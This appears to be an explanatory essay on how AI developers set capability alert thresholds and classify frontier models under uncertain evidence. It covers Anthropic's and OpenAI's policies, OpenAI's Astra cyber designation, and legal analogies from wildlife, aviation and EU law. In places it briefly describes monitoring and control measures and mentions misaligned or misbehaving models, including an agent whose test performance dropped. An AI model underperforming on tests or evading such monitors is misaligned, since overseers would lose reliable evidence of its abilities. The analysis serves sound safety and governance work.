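Lowering the alert is only one way to respond. The table shows where to set the alert if the company changes one part of the example at a time, or if its tests are less accurate.

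| Change to the example | Alert if ability doubles every 4 months | Alert if ability doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Tests every month | 14 hours | 5 hours |
| Safeguards prepared in advance, so that installing them takes one month | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Training pauses at the alert until safeguards are ready | 24 hours | 14 hours |
| Models may be twice as capable as they appear | 5 hours | 1.25 hours |

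If the company prepares its safeguards in advance, an alert at 10 hours is early enough even at the faster rate. Pausing helps more, because the company's models stop improving while it catches up. However, a pause does not stop outsiders from finding better ways to use a model that is already on sale.

Allowing for measurement error can lower an alert threshold so far that it becomes useless. The top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. Using 5.5 for m would move the alert in the original example from 10 hours to 1.8. The bottom of METR's interval, 5 hours, is well above that, so the alert would already be on for every leading model and would not distinguish between them. Preparing safeguards in advance and making tests more precise would then do more good than lowering the threshold further.

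Companies sometimes slow down without having found a danger. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, which should shorten the time safeguards take.

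### Margins measured in computing power

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) quantified the safety margin in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. A developer who doubles the computing power and also makes training twice as efficient increases effective compute fourfold.

The company committed to test its models after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the level of concern. A model that crossed the warning level just after one test could grow by a factor of four before the next, leaving a margin of 1.5 times so that training could continue while the testers worked.

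This margin did not have to cover the time needed to prepare safeguards, because Anthropic had promised to pause training if they were not ready. During a pause, staff would check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they would write a new one and update the policy before training resumed. If the model was close to the next level of risk, training would stay paused until the company had installed the security measures for that level. If the model had already passed that level, staff would immediately lock down the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

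Scheduling tests by effective compute rather than by calendar has the advantage that tests come sooner when progress speeds up. For illustration, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions effective compute growing by a factor of 9 in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, and the spare factor of 1.5 gives testers a little over two months. If the pace of progress doubled, to a factor of 81 in a year, tests would come about every four months, but testers would have only about one month to finish them. The policy acknowledges that serious tests can be very time-consuming.

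Anthropic dropped the factor of six in October 2024. According to the 2026 policy's record of changes, it did so because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be, and it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because frequent testing had left teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. A shorter interval reduces the margin needed for growth between tests, but it increases the margin needed for error if the tests get worse.

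Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) replaced the numerical safety margin with a requirement that staff show a model was "sufficiently far" below each capability threshold, using strong tests and about as much effort as a realistic attacker would make. Staff also had to forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation would raise the model's scores before the next full round of tests. If they couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

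The 2025 policy still had one clear early warning. To rule out that a model could automate AI research, Anthropic only had to show that the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have stronger security in place or nearly in place by then. Like Google's alerts, this checkpoint led to preparation and closer testing, but reaching it did not mean that the model could already automate research.

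A fixed number is easier for outsiders to check than "sufficiently far", which left the decision to the chief executive and one other officer. But a number can look precise even when nobody knows whether it is right. The company rewrote the policy again in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but staff could not tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the more thorough studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. No margin works well when each result describes a model that the company has already surpassed.

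Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. One of its current thresholds includes a forecast. The company will treat AI research as automated under its policy if it observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to such automation, and if the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. This is closer to predictive classification than an alert threshold is, because the company can conclude that the threshold itself has been crossed partly on the basis of what it expects.

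### Forecasts under the EU code

The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers asks companies to define tiers of risk and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies must explain its assumptions and uncertainty. Publishing or filing such an estimate does not move any existing model into a higher tier.

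The code also calls for companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that don't bring out all of a model's abilities, and safeguards that work less well than expected. The first two correspond to growth and measurement error in the formula above.

A company can use a forecast of this kind to decide when to start installing safeguards by comparing the early end of the forecast's range with the time it needs to respond. Suppose it expects to reach the next tier in 7 to 18 months, tests every three months, and needs five months to install safeguards. If it waits for the next test to detect a warning, the safeguards could take eight months to be ready, a month after the tier could arrive, so it should start now. A company that planned around the middle of the range would wrongly conclude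 that it had months to spare.

### Whether milder abilities appear first

An alert gives warning only if models pass through a milder stage before the dangerous one. On a scale of task length, 10 hours comes before 40, but a new model could pass both levels between two tests. Many dangers have no single scale, so testers look for precursor capabilities, which are milder abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one.

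Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out what developers must assume when they rely on precursors. The dangerous ability must be impossible without the precursor, and the gap in computing power between the two must be wide enough for tests to catch the precursor in time. Developers must also track everything that makes models more capable, including data, model design and training methods as well as computing power. Some orderings are easy to predict. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a reliable method for establishing such an order in general.

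In their other paper, on what evaluations can and cannot do, Barnett and Thiergart sketch three ways in which events could unfold:

- Tests detect the precursor early, and the developer installs safeguards before the dangerous ability appears.
- The gap is smaller than the developer expected, and the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled test.
- The dangerous ability appears without the expected precursor or at the same time as it, so there is no warning period.

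More frequent tests or a wider margin would help if the dangerous ability appeared soon after its precursor, but neither would help if the two appeared at the same time. That could happen if a third factor produced both. For instance, the engineers with the half-trained model might treat finding flaws in small programs as a precursor to breaking into networks. If a new training method greatly improved the model's planning, the model might learn to do both between one test and the next.

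Precursors are most reliable when they are parts of the dangerous task. In the earlier example of a 30-step break-in, testers who scored the individual steps would see improvement before complete break-ins became common. A precursor is less reliable if earlier models just happened to learn it before the dangerous task, because a different way of training could reverse the order.

A missed warning matters more for some dangers than for others. Thorough testing before release may still reveal an ability that people could misuse, provided that nobody steals the model first. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a model might act harmfully by itself, training it and using it inside the company could already be dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned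 models.

### Tests that detect a danger late or not at all

Even if a precursor appears first, the tests may not detect it. Bova and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically. They place danger on a single scale and define a sensitivity r(y), the rate at which the tests detect an ability at level y. The testers' estimate of the danger is the highest level that any test detects. The model has no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

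If the true level has risen from the threshold y* to y, the probability that the testers have still not detected the crossing is

P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

This formula includes only the sensitivity above the threshold. Tests for milder abilities may show that danger is rising, but they cannot show that a model has crossed the threshold. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, for example, the probability of having missed the crossing is 61% at one level past the threshold and 8% at five levels past.

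The researchers compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, on a scale from 0 to 10. Danger rose by one level per step, and the threshold was level 5 in all but the last case. The average delays exclude crossings the tests never detected.

| Tests | Average delay | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | 0.5 steps | Close to zero |
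| Weak at every level | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6, very weak above it | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above it | 1.27 steps | 40% |
| Either set, with the threshold moved above the point where testing becomes very weak | About 1 step | Over 80% |

Weak tests do surprisingly well if they cover every level, because they get more chances to detect a model that keeps improving. They do badly when coverage ends just above the threshold. The delay of 1.27 steps omits the 40% of cases in which the tests never detected anything, which is the only reason it looks better than 1.5.

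Putting all the effort into the most dangerous levels would also be a mistake. When the researchers reversed the pattern, with very weak tests below level 6 and better ones above it, detection came about one step later than with even coverage. The testers also had little idea of how fast danger was rising before the threshold, which they would need to know to set a margin. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. They add that a developer who starts late has to build the tests in less time and with less information about the trend.

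These figures are illustrations, not measurements of any company's tests. The researchers looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that sensitivities would be hard to work out from them. Real tests also produce false alarms, and real dangers do not lie on a single scale. The results are a good reason to test above an alert threshold as well as below it, but a developer cannot use them to decide how large its margin should be.

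The margin formula optimistically assumes that the first test after a crossing always detects it. If that test misses the crossing and the next one detects it, the company in the example loses another three months. It would then need to set the alert at about 6 hours instead of 10, or at less than one hour if ability doubles every two months.

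## How AI companies classify a model when the evidence is unclear

Even good tests can leave a company unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company still has to classify the model, and the outcome then depends on whether someone must show that the model is dangerous or that it is not.

### The burden of proof

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A criminal court acquits a defendant when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the prosecution has to prove guilt. A medicines regulator normally refuses to approve a drug after inconclusive trials, because the manufacturer has to show that the drug is safe.

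Two companies can agree about the evidence and still classify a model differently. Suppose testers judge that a finished model has a 40% chance of having crossed the threshold for hacking. A company that requires proof of danger might class the model as dangerous only if that probability is above 95%, while one that requires proof of safety might class it as dangerous unless the probability is below 5%. At 40%, the first company clears the model and the second restricts it.

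Another test may not settle the matter. Imagine one that exposes 70% of the models that have the ability and wrongly flags 5% of those that lack it. If the test finds nothing, the probability that this model has the ability falls to

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the test flags the model, the probability rises to about 90%. The probabilities after a flag and after a clean result both lie between 5% and 95%, so the classification depends on the burden of proof and not on the test result. The company that requires proof of safety would accept a clean result only if the test missed at most about 7.5% of dangerous models, instead of 30%.

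The burden of proof also affects how much effort a company puts into testing. A company that restricts only the models it has shown to be dangerous has little commercial reason to improve weak tests, because they keep its products unrestricted. Weak tests cost the company money if it must show that a model is safe. But once it has accepted the stricter safeguards, it may stop testing and never find out whether the model was dangerous.

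### Biology in 2025

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2, the level applied to earlier models. Its safeguards were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check users' inputs and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

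In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 and provisionally activated ASL-3 safeguards for it. Staff had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with such weapons, but they could no longer rule it out. Under its policy at the time, the company had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold to use weaker safeguards. The designation therefore rested on claim (c), that the evidence cannot exclude a present danger.

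OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code to carry out a user's task. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company acknowledges that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help novices enough to be High in biology under its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, but treats the model as High as a precaution. This is claim (c) again, and the test results make the hesitation understandable:

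- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the model did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates, who scored 42%.
- On questions about practical know-how that people normally acquire at the bench, it beat the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, 63%, but not the experts' consensus score of 80%.
- On 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, although even the much older GPT-4o had beaten the human average.
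- On ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly. The earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

Seven specialists also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They found its answers close to an expert's but judged it weaker at multi-step tasks. It still made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars, and inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills. Some of the low scores may have understated the agent's ability. During two sets of questions from SecureBio, it stopped doing long searches and began answering after a few seconds of reasoning, and its performance dropped below o3's.

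OpenAI also justified the designation by noting that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High. Each recent improvement looked minor by itself, but several together could take a model across the threshold. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never see a change large enough to worry about. This argument uses the progress of earlier models to estimate how capable the present model already is, rather than to forecast future capability, which is a legitimate way to support claim (c).

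The same argument also weakens OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The company released the model partly because the retrained version did about as well as o3 in biology. But o3 was presumably one of the models that OpenAI had just placed on the cusp, so matching it is weak evidence of safety.

GPT-5 followed in the same month. It uses a program called a router to send each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again applies the High designation as a precaution, to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and gives the same justification almost word for word. OpenAI had not yet resolved the doubt that prompted the precaution.

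### Cybersecurity, from a forecast to a designation

In cybersecurity, OpenAI began with a forecast. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent was about as good at hacking as o3, and well below the High threshold. It could not complete OpenAI's simulated network attacks unless testers supplied part of the solution as code. Scores then rose on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

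In December the company said it was now planning "as though each new model could reach" High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or if it can give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

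This plan rested on a weak form of claim (d), that a danger will come with further change, because OpenAI expected only that its next models *could* reach High. OpenAI did not reclassify any model it already had. It trained its models to refuse clearly abusive requests, expanded its monitoring, had outside specialists try to defeat its defences, and prepared a programme to give vetted defenders of computer networks more access than other users. A forecast of what could happen is enough to justify preparations like these. Most of them would have been useful eventually even if the next model had not reached High.

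The scores would not have justified much more than that, because two models are too few to establish a trend and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was specialised in programming. If scores had kept rising at the same pace, they would have reached 100% in about six weeks, and the puzzles could then have measured no further progress. Even a perfect score would not have shown whether the model could hack into a well-defended company.

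In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. It had used the same expression for ChatGPT agent, which suggests that this was another precautionary designation rather than a finding that the model had reached High. If so, the deployment did not really confirm OpenAI's December forecast that a model might reach High, because it was still unclear whether this one had. OpenAI later used firmer wording for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it described as assessed at the High threshold.

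### Astra: from suspicion to finding

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced a suspicion about a more serious level, and this time it resolved the doubt within a month. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reports that it had tested a forthcoming model, Astra, over the previous few days. The results and experts' assessments had led it to conclude, the night before the announcement, that it could not rule out the Critical level, which is above High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

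- It can find zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

"Hardened" means deliberately strengthened against attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported at the time that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. The August announcement was therefore a clear example of claim (c).

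Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI tried to find out whether claim (b), that the model could do harm now, was also true. It ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100%, but the flaws were public, so it might have seen the answers in training. This problem, known as contamination, made the score less informative.

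To get around this, staff built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and wrote far less text. It also found two zero-day flaws and used them in an attack, which contamination cannot explain because nobody had published those flaws.

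Security experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a complete attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

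On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The claim had changed from (c) to (b), but many of the protective measures dated from August, when OpenAI only suspected that Astra met the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | OpenAI began to isolate test environments, restrict the model's access to networks and tools, and encrypt and guard its weights more strongly. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new rules. Monitors read the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including in training and tests. |
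| 1 September | Met Critical | OpenAI announced that it would release Astra, but offer advanced hacking work only to a small group of testers at first. Monitors that could stop unauthorised actions would run on customers' use as well. |
| 3 September | Met Critical | OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. |

OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the finding because it judged that the safeguards it had built in the meantime reduced the risk enough. For example, in a test of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The designation caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because of the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved.

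The evidence for the finding is strong, but it does not match the definition exactly. A working attack on a hardened browser proves that the model could take part in such an attack. The definition also requires attacks on "many" critical systems without human intervention. It therefore matters how much the experts steered the model, and OpenAI had to generalise from a handful of targets. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the results together.

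*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, later provided evidence from outside the company. It describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off. This bears directly on the condition about attacks from start to finish, although a simulated network is not a real one with staff defending it.

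### What Astra's case shows about precaution

If OpenAI had required proof of danger, it would have handled Astra under its older controls for another 25 days, when the model could probably already break out of a hardened browser. OpenAI kept training Astra in August, so the September tests do not strictly establish what the 7 August weights could do. But much of the work OpenAI describes from those weeks was meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and respect restrictions, which is unlikely to have created the ability to break out.

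The case therefore shows that a company can usefully act on a doubt before resolving it. A single case can't establish how often such doubts are justified, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Nobody knows whether a thief or a misbehaving copy of Astra would have caused harm without the August controls.

Astra was also an unusually easy case. The suspicion arose from strong results shortly before the finding, so OpenAI may already have had much of the evidence. Hacking ability is also relatively easy to confirm, because testers can attack a browser on their own computers and see whether the exploit works. They can't ethically ask novices to build a biological weapon. So Astra's confirmation is little reason to think that Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent had crossed their thresholds in biology.

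OpenAI's suspicion that a model it already had was dangerous is not evidence for predictive classification, because better tests of that model could settle the question. The company also classified later models as Critical, but it did so after assessing them. Mowshowitz quotes its November determination that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In the same assessment, OpenAI looked at each model individually and found that Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol did not, even though the two were released together.

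### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic still described its models as being in a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. They answered enough questions correctly to pass most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It also could not argue convincingly that the risk was high, because a model that passes such tests may still be unable to guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

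The calculation with the 40% model shows why such tests stop being useful. A result changes the probability only if dangerous and harmless models tend to get different results. Once nearly every strong model passes, a pass barely changes the probability.

Stronger evidence takes longer to collect. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, with real experiments at a laboratory bench, but the results were still ambiguous, and more capable models were available by the time such studies finished. If a trial showed that an old model gave beginners dangerous help, a more capable successor could probably do the same unless its safeguards prevented it. But a finding that the old model was harmless would be only weak evidence that the successor was safe, because its greater capability could make it dangerous.

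Anthropic responded to the doubt by applying the stricter safeguards, as its policy required. This was manageable at ASL-3. But the company had also hoped that if a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act too. By its own account, this mostly failed, partly because its uncertainty made for a weak case. An official asked to restrict everyone's models will want to know whether the danger is real, even though a company can restrict its own model merely because it cannot rule the danger out.

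Anthropic had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, but it expected them to include protection against hackers working for powerful states. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the security needed to stop the most capable of these hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. If a company must treat a model as dangerous whenever its tests are inconclusive, it could be required to install safeguards that it cannot build alone. It would then have to stop developing the model or break its own rule.

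Anthropic rewrote its policy rather than define the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, which it thought would defeat the policy's purpose. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals, such as finding unconventional ways to secure model weights, and Anthropic promises to grade its progress towards them. Regular risk reports must explain how a model's abilities, the ways people could misuse it and the safeguards fit together. In certain circumstances, outside experts must review the reports with little or nothing redacted.

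At the higher levels of danger, Anthropic now mainly has to explain its reasoning in public when doubt remains. It defends the change by arguing that a company's promises should be difficult but achievable. The change removed less protection than it might seem, because the old rule triggered safeguards that had not been defined. Still, the old policy made doubt burdensome for the company, which is the main advantage of requiring a company to show that its model is safe. Explaining a decision in public is much easier than putting a safeguard in place.

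It can still be unclear how to classify a model, but the doubt is now about Critical, the level above High. In November 2026 OpenAI classified its GPT-6.2 models as High in biology, the same level it had given ChatGPT agent as a precaution more than a year earlier. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models should be classified as Critical but is not confident that they shouldn't.

### Acting on a model that does not exist yet

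In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of a new model. Unlike Claude Opus 4 and Astra, this model did not yet exist for testers to examine. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should slow down enough to get through the present stage safely, but that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. The delay, from November to January, was part of this slowdown, because Anthropic had decided that the new generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, adds that Amodei will extend the delay if progress by January does not satisfy him.

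Only claim (d) can apply to such a model. It has no weights, so it cannot have done harm, cannot do harm now, and cannot have inconclusive test results. But Anthropic needed only to expect that the model would be more capable than the last one, and to judge that its own security and alignment work were not yet good enough. It did not need to classify the model as dangerous or predict when it would learn a particular skill. Staff can check a company's security today, so its current state is a much firmer basis for a decision than a forecast of what the model will do.

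Putting safeguards in place before training also avoids having to set a safety margin for models that keep improving. The Associated Press reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Having safeguards in place before training helps more when models improve faster.

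OpenAI had done something similar in August. It held back some large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter requirements for the training environment. It restarted one of those runs on 28 August, after meeting the requirements. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it announced its finding about Astra.

Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, based on a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is presumably small mainly because the company's research continues during the delay, so the training run can use six more weeks of discoveries when it starts.

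The same group expects a waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research to slow progress more than Anthropic's delay of a single training run, because the wait applies again to each new model. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to make later models more capable. The group's median estimate is that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work, assuming the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

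All these figures depend on a simulation with wide uncertainty. They also don't measure whether the delay served its stated purpose, which was to gain time for work on security and alignment. Two or three days of postponement would be a poor result for an attempt to slow AI down, but an attempt to protect the next model's weights before they exist should be judged by how much harder those weights are to steal in January than they would have been in November.

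Outsiders can't easily check that, or even whether there was a delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training some models and would spend the time on post-training, as it might have done anyway. The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, where a false statement carries legal risk.

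According to Amodei's essay, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside researchers with roughly the same access as employees. They could compare a training run's original schedule with its actual start date and inspect the security work done in between. They could not settle how much security is enough for an untested model, and for now Anthropic decides that itself.

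## How safety law separates existing danger from expected danger

Legislators dealt with expected danger long before large AI models existed. American wildlife law has a separate label, "threatened", for species that are likely to become endangered. American aviation law lets a regulator act on aircraft that are still sound, but only after it has found a fault in another aircraft of the same design. Most AI laws instead use the amount of computation in a model's training as a proxy for danger, because a company can calculate this before the model exists.

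### Endangered and threatened species

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 classifies a species as endangered if it is in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant portion of its range, and as threatened if it is likely to become endangered within the foreseeable future. Officials must base either classification on the best scientific and commercial data available. The Act itself forbids people to kill or harm endangered animals, but the responsible agency decides which protections threatened animals receive.

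In 2008 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear as threatened based on projections of Arctic sea ice, from which the bears hunt seals. It treated the next 45 years as the foreseeable future. There were then about 20,000 to 25,000 polar bears, and the Service did not claim that the species was close to extinction.

Alaska and several hunting groups sued, arguing that the evidence was too uncertain for any listing. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, also sued, arguing that the bear was already endangered. The Service replied that an endangered species is one currently on the brink of extinction. A federal trial court upheld the threatened label in 2011, and an appeals court affirmed in 2013. The projections were enough to support the threatened label, which concerns future danger, but the Service did not have to treat them as proof that the bear was already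 on the brink of extinction.

Another agency, the National Marine Fisheries Service, looked much further ahead when it listed a population of Pacific bearded seals as threatened in 2012, based on projected ice loss up to 2100. A trial judge struck the listing down in 2014 as too speculative. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reinstated it in *Alaska Oil & Gas Association v. Pritzker* (2016), holding that the agency did not have to wait until the seals' habitat was gone. The judges accepted that the projections for the second half of the century were less certain, but found that the agency had been open about this and handled it reasonably.

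Separate labels for endangered and threatened animals let officials act on a forecast without overstating an animal's current condition. If the forecast fails, they will still have correctly described the animal's condition when they listed it. This design works less well when both labels have the same consequences. For decades the Fish and Wildlife Service by default gave threatened animals most of the protections for endangered ones, so the labels differed less in practice than in definition. It made an exception for the polar bear, writing a special rule that relied mainly on protections in other laws and did not use the listing to restrict greenhouse gas emissions.

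A similar label for AI would cover a much shorter period. The Act doesn't define the foreseeable future as a set number of years. Officials look as far ahead as they can reasonably rely on their predictions, and with climate models they could look decades ahead. Recent forecasts of AI hacking skill were off by 20 percentage points after only one year, so the foreseeable future for that skill is a year at most.

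The "threatened" label applies to a species, which survives as its members die and others replace them, so the bears at risk in 2050 will belong to the species that officials listed in 2008. In AI, the label would suit a company's series of models or a training project, which can continue as new versions replace old ones, but not a saved checkpoint, which is a single fixed version.

### A fault in one aircraft

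Under section 39.5 of the US aviation regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an order called an airworthiness directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product, such as an aircraft or an engine, and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. If inspectors find a crack in the wing of an old airliner, the FAA can order checks on every aircraft of that design, including newer ones with uncracked wings, because the same stresses will probably crack those too.

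The FAA's rule requires a finding that one aircraft has a fault now, even if the fault has not caused an accident. The rule then allows a prediction about other aircraft built the same way, and their shared design gives that prediction a firm basis. The FAA cannot use the rule against a fault that it only expects and that no aircraft yet has.

A correct classification does not guarantee an adequate remedy. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA correctly judged that other aircraft of the same design shared a fault that could push the nose down in response to one bad sensor reading. It issued an emergency directive nine days after the crash, but the directive only required changes to the flight manual. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia four months later.

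The FAA's rule would suit copies of an AI model even better than it suits aircraft, because copies with the same weights share every fault. A successor with new weights is more like a new type design, and testers would have to find the fault again before such a rule could apply to it. A regulator could define "design" more broadly to cover all the models a company trained by similar methods, but the sharp change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's honeypot test suggests that such models can differ too much to be treated as one design.

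### What the EU predicts and what it presumes

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate such a model, test it with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

*Article 51*, as reproduced on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, places a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication).

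A company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 52*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company ought to know. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. For many language models, they can use the approximation

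C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose the company in the earlier example plans to sell its finished model in Europe. The model will have 200 billion parameters and train on 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 operations. If nothing else added to the total, the Act would apply as follows.

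| Point in the project | Operations so far | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company has settled its plans but not started training | None | It knows that the model will pass the threshold, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks |
| Engineers save the halfway checkpoint | 0.9 × 10^25 | The Commission knows about the project, but the presumption does not yet apply |
| Training is about 56% complete | 1.0 × 10^25 | As training goes beyond this point, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities and the extra duties apply |
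| Training ends | 1.8 × 10^25 | The classification stands unless the Commission accepts an argument against it |

Only the notification depends on a forecast of how much computation the company will use. Computation is much easier to predict than hacking ability, because the company chooses the amount. The later classification depends on computation the company has already carried out. The Act presumes from that total that the model already has a certain capability, and that a model with this capability poses a systemic risk. It never classes a model as risky because the model will become capable later. Like the tier forecasts in the EU's voluntary code, a notification warns the regulator without changing the model's class.

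The Act has no equivalent of "threatened" for the period after a company gives notification but before its model reaches the threshold, and the guidelines leave the company's duties during that time a little unclear. They state that the extra duties begin when the model meets the condition for classification, but also that risk assessment should run throughout the model's life, which they date from the start of the large pre-training run. A cautious company would start assessing the model at once, since it knows the duties are coming.

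The guidelines also treat a model as the same model at every stage of its development, as a defender of the argument from expected development might. But the Commission has a narrower aim, which is to stop companies from treating every update as a new model with its own paperwork.

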